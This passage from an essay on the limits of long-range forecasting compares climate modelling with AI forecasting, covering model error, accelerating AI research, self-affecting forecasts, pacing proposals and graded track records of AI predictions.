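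The best-known case is James Hansen's 1988 climate projection. His middle scenario, which he considered the most plausible, gave about 50% too much warming. His physics was roughly right. Most of the error came from overestimating future levels of methane and of the industrial gases that trap heat and damage the ozone layer. Governments had agreed in 1987 to limit those industrial gases and later tightened the limits several times, so the gases added less warming than he had assumed.

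Hausfather's correction shows that the models deserved trust as conditional forecasts, but it is possible only afterwards, so it wouldn't have helped a planner in 1988 who needed to know the temperature in 2017. Nobody can make the same correction for a failed AI forecast, because there is no agreed measure of competitive pressure. The forecaster can blame either the theory or the inputs, and outsiders can't tell which was wrong.

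Lorenz saw that outside conditions limit long-range prediction even without human influence. If they vary irregularly, forecasters will eventually be unable to predict them or their effects. He also warned that a formula that fits the data well may fail outside the range of those data. For example, some models used the Earth's temperature to calculate how much sunlight it reflects, with a formula based on measurements from a warm period between ice ages. The same formula could be badly wrong during an ice age.

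### Small errors in the model itself

Chaos makes small errors in the starting state grow. The philosopher Roman Frigg, the statistician Leonard Smith and their colleagues have argued that small errors in a model's equations can be just as harmful, and harder to deal with. Erica Thompson, who worked with Smith, named this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect.

Their main example, in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014), is a population of fish in a pond. Let *x* be the population as a share of the largest possible one. The forecaster's model and the true rule, which one can simplify to the second line, are:

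model's next value: *y* = 4*x*(1 − *x*)

true next value: *y* − 0.02 × *y*(1 − *y*)

Starting from the same value, the model and the true population never differ by more than 0.005 after a single step. But even if the forecaster knows the starting state perfectly and both start at exactly 0.3, they differ by 0.025 after six steps. After eleven, the model gives 0.17 while the true population is 0.91.

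Weather forecasters handle uncertainty about starting conditions by running a model many times from slightly different states and treating the results as probabilities. Frigg and colleagues showed that this doesn't help when the model itself is wrong, because every run uses the same wrong equation. In their example, the model's probabilities were badly misleading within about eight steps, and someone who used them to set betting odds would go bankrupt. They used this result to criticize official projections for the United Kingdom, which gave probabilities for the climate of areas 25 kilometres across as far ahead as the 2080s.

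Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in *The Adventures of Climate Science in the Sweet Land of Idle Arguments* (2016), and Winsberg developed the criticism with Lukas Nabergall and Alejandro Navas in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2019). They objected that a hand-picked equation shows only that the effect is possible. Frigg's side had also cited theorems about structural stability, which concern whether a small change to the equations alters the overall pattern of a system's paths. The critics pointed out that a pattern can change in this mathematical sense without large forecast errors, and that the theorems don't establish how fast errors grow. Nobody has proved that a typical small error in a climate model ruins its projections.

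The fish example itself partly supports the critics. The model's long-run average population is 0.5, and the true average is about 0.4975 (a first-order calculation). So the error in the equation ruins predictions of the population at a particular time but hardly affects the long-run average, which is the kind of quantity climate scientists usually want.

That reassurance fails when a system is close to a threshold. In the landscape with two valleys, the left-hand valley disappears once the forcing passes 0.385. If the true forcing is 0.39 and a model uses 0.38, the model predicts that a ball starting on the left will settle at about −0.6, while the real ball rolls across to about 1.2. An error of less than 3% in the forcing changes the number of possible end states from two to one. Frigg's warning therefore applies most strongly to detailed probabilities for distant dates and to any system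 that might be near such a threshold, which forecasters can rarely rule out for an economy or a government.

### A ceiling on long-range confidence

Doubt about the model changes the earlier half-life calculation a great deal. The event was certain to happen eventually, with a 50% chance in any ten years. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that it can never happen, perhaps because the technology it requires is impossible. The chance that it has happened after *t* years is then:

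*p* = 0.8 × (1 − 2^(−*t*/10))

| Lead time | Expected squared error if the event must happen | If there is a 20% chance that it can't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 10 years | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 50 years | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.16 |

The 50-year forecast is now less accurate than the one-year forecast, though it was more accurate before. Choosing an even later date doesn't help, because the expected error never falls below 0.16. If the chance that the event is impossible is more than about 6%, no forecast for a later date is better than the one for next year.

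If 50 years pass without the event, the forecaster's probability that it is impossible rises from 20% to 89%, but the forecaster can't use that evidence in a forecast made today.

Confidence in the warming forecast also has a limit. If the forecaster's best estimate is still 0.02 degrees a year but its standard error is also 0.02, there is a 16% chance that the true trend is towards cooling.

| Years ahead | Chance of being warmer than this year, trend known | Trend uncertain |
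|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 10 | 92% | 79% |
| 30 | 99.999% | 83% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 84% |

The distant forecast is still more certain than the near one, but its certainty never passes 84%. Forecasting over more years makes the yearly noise less important but doesn't reduce the risk of having the trend's direction wrong. To be 98% sure of the long-run direction, the forecaster would need a standard error about half the size of the trend.

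The same thing limits how confident forecasters can be about AI. If a forecaster is 80% sure that competition pushes towards full automation, and has no other reason to expect full automation, choosing a later date can't make them 99% sure that it will happen.

### Whether AI has a forcing like carbon dioxide

Climate scientists can treat carbon dioxide as an outside condition because it changes slowly, the weather has little effect on it, and they can measure it very precisely. The nearest equivalents for AI are competition, investment and computing power. Computing power can at least be measured, but investors can change their minds within a year, governments can restrict the supply of chips, and AI companies now use AI to make better AI.

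A measure that OpenAI published in November 2026 shows how quickly one of the trends can change. A language model is built by first training it to predict a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

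*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Even with more than three years of steady data, a forecaster who extended the first line would have expected the next year's improvement to take about seven years.

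Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure why this happened. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord thinks the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and was now catching up, using two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power.

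If OpenAI was catching up, the fast decline should end once it has caught up, but if AI is speeding up the research, the decline could continue or get even faster. The 13 models in the data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so an extrapolation to 2030 depends mainly on which one the forecaster prefers.

There is also evidence that overall progress is steadier than the methods behind it. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2's pretraining was barely better than GPT-4's, although the models came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models still improved greatly in those years, mainly through later stages of training. We would expect the company to find another method like this if competition kept pushing it to improve its models. Someone who predicted that models would get much better would therefore have been right, but could easily have been wrong about how.

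### When AI becomes part of its own forcing

AI increasingly contributes to AI research, whereas the weather doesn't produce carbon dioxide. METR investigated Anthropic and found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The investigators thought AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued.

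Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a smaller role to AI. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and he uses this model of how the two combine:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Doubling the pace takes 3.5 times as much labour if computing power stays the same, but only twice as much if computing power also doubles. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would buy more computing power for them, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. But AI would also have contributed indirectly, because Anthropic would have bought some of the extra computing power in response to what AI could do.

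Outsiders also know much less about this than about carbon dioxide. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the process as a loop in which better AI does more research work, this work adds to the total research effort, and the extra effort produces better AI. He has become more confident that better AI will do more research work, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit how much that work adds to the total effort.

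Small differences in the strength of such a loop have large effects on dates. Suppose the first step of progress takes a year and each later step takes 10% less time than the one before. Five steps then take 4.1 years and 20 steps take 8.8. If each step instead takes 10% more time than the last, five steps take 6.1 years and 20 steps take 57. Someone who has seen only the first two or three steps, with some noise in the timing, may not be able to tell the two cases apart.

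Both versions reach the twentieth step, so a forecast that AI will eventually get there holds in either case. The uncertainty may still undermine a forecast of what the world will be like by then, because governments and safety researchers would have less than nine years to prepare in one version and more than half a century in the other.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts about AI can affect nearly everything that drives AI, whereas a climate forecast can affect how much people emit but not the physics of the atmosphere. Suppose the chance of a disaster would be 30% if nobody warned of it, and that each percentage point in a published warning leads people to take precautions that lower the risk by half a point. A forecaster who publishes 30% will be wrong, because the risk falls to 15%. Only a forecast of 20% stays accurate once people have heard it, because it lowers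 the risk by 10 points, to 20%.

A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts more likely. If investors hear that AI will soon be extremely valuable, they may supply the money that makes it so. Suppose the chance of some breakthrough again starts at 30%, but each point in the forecast now adds half a point. The forecast that remains accurate after people respond to it is then 60%. In either case, the forecaster has to know how people will respond, which is a question about psychology and politics rather than computers.

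For this reason, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, recommends forecasts that depend on stated choices. A forecast that an event has a 20% chance of happening is little use to an official who wants to know whether a particular policy would change that chance. Separate forecasts with and without the policy would be more useful, and they remain meaningful if people react, as long as forecasters include the reaction.

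Pretraining loss may soon provide a real example. Pachocki proposed that companies use it to set common limits on AI development, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One drawback is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns in later training, such as reinforcement learning, so companies that adopted the limits would have a reason to put more effort into those later stages. The loss curve might then level off because of the agreement, and forecasters who took this for a technical slowdown would be misled.

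### How much a six-week delay changes

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for slower progress, partly in response to the trend itself. He explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay was meant to improve the model's security and alignment. He called it "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

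The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that this would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's other research continued during the six weeks, so the company lost little of the work that leads to later models.

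Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model for its own AI research, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026) added such a waiting period to the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Length | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting off one model's pretraining | At least 42 days | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
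| Wait before using each new model for research | 14 days | 37 days, for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| The same, but longer | 60 days | 126 days, for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

The pretraining delay shifts the path by only about 6% of the delay's length, while the waiting periods shift it by more than twice their length. Each wait slows the research that leads to the next model, and these losses add up over several generations. Companies continue their research with the previous model in the meantime, which limits the total loss. So a choice can matter much more if it interrupts the loop in which AI improves AI. However, all three estimates come from versions of one model, and all would be wrong if that model's assumptions about the strength of the loop were wrong.

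The figures also measure only dates. Six extra weeks could affect the eventual outcome far more than a two-day delay suggests if Anthropic used them to find a serious fault in its methods. Even a much longer delay might not improve the outcome if the company learned nothing from it.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from AI depends heavily on what developers and governments do, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Lifland agrees that choices matter but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Both disagree with those who think that competition makes the outcome impossible to change.

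### A rule that changed in three days

Governments can change the conditions even faster than companies can. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department filed a new rule on advanced AI chips that took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers.

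The United States already restricted exports of the chips, but a Chinese company could still use chips in another country over the internet. BIS (2026), the bureau that issued the rule, said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the export restrictions this way.

The effect could be large for Chinese developers that depend on chips in other countries. Anyone forecasting which country will lead in 2028 therefore also has to forecast American policy, which may change again before then.

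The rule's effect on the distant future is much harder to predict. It might help American companies keep their lead long enough to agree on safety measures. It might also encourage China to make better chips of its own, leaving the two countries more evenly matched in 2040 than they would otherwise have been. Either effect would change only how the world gets there if it is heading for one end state, but could help decide which end state it reaches if it is near a boundary between several.

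### Limits that turned out not to exist

Some long-range forecasts depend on claims that something will never be possible. These forecasts seem unlikely to be affected by shifts in politics and investment, but some rest on conjectures. One such conjecture was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026.

The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of values for *n* true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. One can try every combination, but there are 2^*n* of them. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi hypothesized that any method must take exponential time in the worst case. The time might grow as 2^(*n*/10) or 2^(*n*/1,000), but the exponent would always be at least some fixed fraction of *n*.

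Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a computer-checked proof. The New York Times described the refutation in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. Anthropic refuted the hypothesis separately, and *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, the company's paper, reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

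The refutation doesn't make such puzzles easy. Suppose a new method took 2^√*n* steps where an old one took 2^(*n*/10). With 10,000 variables, the number of steps would fall from 2^1,000 to 2^100, which is still far too many for any computer. Whether 3-SAT has a truly fast method is the P versus NP problem, which remains open.

The larger loss was to the results that had assumed the hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis implied that no method for finding a group of *k* mutual friends in a large network could be dramatically better than checking every possible group, even with a special method designed for each *k*. That may still be true, but computer scientists now need another reason to believe it. A proof that assumes the hypothesis is a conditional forecast, and if the assumption is false, the proof no longer supports its conclusion, however careful the later steps are.

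Some limits, by contrast, have been proved, and no advance in AI will change them. For example, Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. But a proved limit holds only under the assumptions of its proof. Any program that sorts *n* items by comparing pairs needs a number of comparisons that, in the worst case, grows at least in proportion to *n* log *n*. A program that sorts whole numbers by their digits can be faster because it doesn't compare pairs.

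In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used reasoning like Turing's to argue that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it would harm people. Even so, people might be able to check a particular AI, or build one in a form that can be checked. The limit is permanent, but a forecast that people will fail to control superintelligence also depends on assumptions that might stop being true.

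### Outcomes nobody has listed

The uncertainty discussed so far concerns possibilities that someone has thought of, but forecasters may not have thought of the outcome that will happen. In their work on longtermism, Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, because the scientific and industrial revolutions would not have occurred to them.

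Those people couldn't have fixed the problem by adjusting the probabilities of the futures on their list, because the one that mattered wasn't on it. One response is to add a catch-all entry for everything unlisted. In the earlier forecast for 2200, the four named states totaled 95%, which left 5% for the catch-all. That 5% needs some support, and a forecaster can't get it by examining outcomes that nobody has described.

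The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin (2013) suggest learning from how often unforeseen things have mattered in similar cases. The Good–Turing estimate is a statistical method of this sort. If a naturalist catches 50 butterflies and 10 of them belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly will be a new species is about 10 in 50, or 20%. The method works because the naturalist keeps sampling the same forest. Forecasters of AI have no past transitions to superintelligence to sample, and the transitions to farming and industry may be too different to help.

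The problem gets worse with lead time. Suppose there is a 5% chance in each decade of an important development that no current list includes. A list that looks complete today then has a 95% chance of still being complete after a decade, about 60% after a century and about 8% after 500 years. That chance would stop falling only if the world entered a state that new developments couldn't disturb, and the forecaster would have to establish this without knowing what those developments might be.

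A broader question can avoid gaps in the list. "Either people will control the most capable AI systems in 2200 or they won't" covers every outcome, if people agree on what control means. The forecaster still has to divide 100% between the two answers, and an unlisted development could make either one more likely. Assuming that such developments cancel out is a further claim about things nobody has thought of. A medieval forecaster who assumed this would have expected the future to resemble the one on the list, with a few surprises in each direction.

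## What the record of near-term and long-range forecasts shows

Checking old forecasts against outcomes can show how much such problems matter in practice. Many predictions about AI one to three years ahead can now be checked, but far fewer predictions made decades ahead can, and most of those come from politics or futurists' books.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters to answer 172 questions about threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The answers to 38 of the questions are now known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores them. The forecasters clearly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

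| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people overestimated progress in green technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

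Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, neither group beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the recent trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't beat the trend formula either. Many of the questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly, which suits such formulas. The formulas also use the latest data, so they are harder to beat than a baseline that doesn't use current data.

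### Surveys and panels since then

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people filled in a survey about AI progress in the coming year. They were mostly junior AI professionals and unusually bullish. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

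| Measure, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
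| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Forecasters did well on most of the test scores and much worse on effects outside the laboratory. Revenue was the biggest surprise. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. They typically expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 would have brought it to only about $19 billion.

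Expert panels have been slower to expect progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts who answer new questions every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public who answer the same questions. In one round, the panel forecast METR's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert takes to do software tasks that the best AI completes 80% of the time. It was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR reported a model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

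In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, checked his own and other people's forecasts after 18 months of rapid progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. In August 2025, Todd had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most panellists expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated the pace, and things they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

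Todd says he made two mistakes in his early forecasts. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and because he couldn't tell whether this would last, he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't appreciated that on a steady exponential trend, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. But he and most other forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP or employment by now.

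### A scenario that ran ahead of events

In AI 2027, a detailed scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI takes over programming and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the scenario's descriptions of what AI would be like were on schedule.

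The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was two months at most. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly exceeded the forecast.

The overall grade of 65% comes from averaging within categories first. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, because seven of them are about computing power, where the scenario did well. By October 2026 Todd put the pace at 70–90%, which made AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at, even though many readers had thought it wild.

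At 65% of the original pace, the scenario's rise from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. A score like this helps with dates, but it can't test the scenario's predictions about what a superintelligence would do, because nobody has built one yet.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the Riemann hypothesis

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made of puzzle-like environments. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that when the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all of the environments and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

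A forecaster can't extrapolate a trend from a single score near zero. The previous version of the test would have been a better guide. OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and Astra scored 95.8% on it 18 months later. A forecaster who expected scores on the new version to rise at the same speed would have guessed September 2027, which was ten months late but far closer than the guess of anyone who took the 1% as a sign that AI couldn't do such tasks.

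The case also shows how much can depend on a question's wording. The forecast "A model will score at least 90% by the end of 2026" had come true by November with the adapted setup but not with the standard one.

Forecasters did even worse on famous mathematical problems. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. AI solved the prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in September 2026, and proved the Riemann hypothesis two months later.

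In a LEAP survey run between 18 August and 15 September 2025, the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave about a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the prize problems by 2030 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

These forecasts look terrible, but the question's rules complicate the scoring. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a solution counts only once the Clay Institute accepts it, which can't happen until two years after publication. He therefore gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. A proof published in late 2026 can't qualify before late 2028, so his 2% should score very well, even though AI solved two of the problems the year before the deadline. The only prize problem solved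 earlier, the Poincaré conjecture, took seven years from publication to official acceptance. At that speed, even the 2030 question would resolve as no.

Some of the panel's 20% may therefore reflect slow procedure more than doubts about AI. But the procedure could account for only a few years of the error in the 2054 estimate.

Mayland gave most weight to a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the beginning of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a prize problem. OpenAI announced the first solution about 20 months later. This doesn't show that people should have listened to Hassabis, because his remark was one of many by company leaders, and we remember it partly because it came close.

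### How the choice of predictions changes the score

Collections of graded AI predictions give very different impressions. The annual State of AI Report makes about ten checkable predictions for the following twelve months. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions, and only one of the five settled by August 2026 had come true. With five results, the true hit rate for such predictions could be anywhere from under 1% to over 70%.

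*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as still undecided. The wrong prediction was that AI models anyone can download would become less important.

A site that collects the boldest claims will probably get a low score even if AI is fairly predictable, while choosing safer claims can give a report a respectable one. We can't learn much from either score unless the forecasters also gave probabilities. Forecasters who are right 48% of the time were overconfident if they were 90% sure of each claim, but about as accurate as they expected if they were 50% sure.

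### Political forecasts over 25 years

The best evidence on long-range forecasts comes from questions that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies experts' predictions, asked in 1988 and 1997. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored the answers after the last came due in 2022. The forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered questions about changes to national borders.

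The researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, and limited their questions to kinds of change that happen in between 5% and 25% of cases over 25 years. Asking who will be president of the United States in 25 years, which nobody can predict, would have made long-range forecasting look hopeless, while asking whether Ireland would build a nuclear bomb would have made it look too easy.

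*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) reports that specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons at all three lead times. They had no advantage on borders, which made up more than half of the questions. A commentary, *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), suggests that nuclear programmes are so technical that a well-informed outsider will miss important facts. Accuracy also fell faster on borders than on nuclear weapons as lead time grew.

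Knowledge of a slow process can stay useful for 25 years, but forecasts showed no sign of improving with distance. Some of the decline in accuracy would have occurred even with perfect forecasters. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it will have happened is 5% after five years and 22% after 25. The expected squared error for someone who knows these odds rises from 0.05 to 0.17, and starts falling only after 69 years, when the chance passes 50%. Tetlock's 25-year questions were all on the rising side of that curve. Claims that long-range AI forecasts are more reliable are usually about events that someone considers nearly inevitable, which would be on the falling side, so his results don't directly refute them.

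The results also depend on how history happened to turn out. The specialists' advantage grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war. They acknowledge other weaknesses, including small samples and forecasters who had to rush, and say it is surprising that they found anything worth reporting.

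Their paper also notes that people tend to underestimate how quickly a risk accumulates, which matters for any forecast with a distant deadline. A 1% yearly risk of nuclear war comes to 63% over a century if the years are independent, but someone who averages the yearly figures will answer 1%, and someone who adds them will answer 100%. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance of happening in five years should give it 67% in 25 if the risk stays constant. If people instead raise the first figure only slightly, their long-range forecasts will be too uncertain for reasons unrelated to how predictable the event is.

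### Why the older record is so hard to read

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, looked for other studies of forecasts at least ten years ahead and was mostly disappointed by the results. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reports that old forecasts often can't be scored. For example, someone predicted in 1964 that a "central data storage facility" with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet makes this right in quite different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

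Some forecasts were precise, such as one from 1972 that put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million in 2000, about ten too high. But the forecasters hardly ever said how confident they were, and nobody recorded what a simple method would have predicted at the time. A list of claims like "world population will be above five billion in ten years" would look impressive but take no skill. Often nobody planned to check the results, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

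The scored records of futurists have the same problems. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* discusses a review he commissioned from Arb Research, which graded old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Later that year, the programmer Dan Luu examined a different group in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* and was much less impressed. He judged about 7% of Ray Kurzweil's predictions to be accurate, while Kurzweil had given himself 86% when reviewing his own predictions for 2009. These scores depend heavily on which predictions the scorer includes and how generously the scorer reads them.

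### Right about what, wrong about when

Muehlhauser's list includes another prediction from 1964, that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Readers today will probably think of current AI and conclude that the forecaster had the right idea but set the date a couple of decades too early. The AI researchers who expected a prize problem to be solved in about 2054 seem to have set the date too late. Company leaders had the right idea but set the date slightly too early.

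Such cases are weaker evidence than they seem that outcomes are easier to foresee than dates. We mostly remember predictions of things that eventually happened, so we would find plenty of these cases even if outcomes were hard to foresee.

In a hypothetical set of 100 old predictions, each naming an invention and a date, 20 of the inventions appeared on time, 20 appeared late and 60 have never appeared. The forecasters were right about the invention 40% of the time. But a historian who starts from the inventions that exist and looks up who predicted them will find only 40 of the predictions, all of them right about the invention and half of them wrong about the date. Inventions then look perfectly predictable and their timing looks like chance, only because the search excluded the 60 failures.

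Vagueness adds to this effect, because a phrase like "high-IQ machines" can be read to fit whatever happens, while a precise date is easy to get wrong. A prediction without a deadline can never fail, since its supporters can always say it hasn't happened yet. A fair count would need a complete list of predictions, compiled before anyone knew the results, with outcomes defined as strictly as dates.

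### Whether good short-range forecasters know more about 2100

The 2022 tournament was partly designed to test whether people who do well on short-range questions can be trusted on long-range ones, which take too long to score. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

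Epoch AI similarly found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well at predicting 2025 as people who expected them later.

Part of the reason may be that the two sides' views didn't lead to different answers on the short-range questions. The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Two people could disagree this much about 2100 and still make the same forecast about the price of hydrogen.

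The AI questions separated the two groups better. The experts gave the four outcomes in the first table two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four happened for much the same reason, that language models improved faster than people expected. Counted as one surprise, they favour the experts by perhaps three to one. Multiplying the four ratios together would give about 65 to 1, but only if the results were independent. This is evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI better. It is much weaker evidence about whether powerful AI would kill everyone, because fast progress is compatible with either answer.

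Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also report that the experts and superforecasters spent four months exchanging arguments, with rewards for good ones, and hardly changed each other's minds. When the tournament's next large group of questions comes due in 2030, the results will show whether people who are accurate over eight years have distinctive views about 2100. That would be somewhat better evidence than is available now.

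### A warning from the stock market

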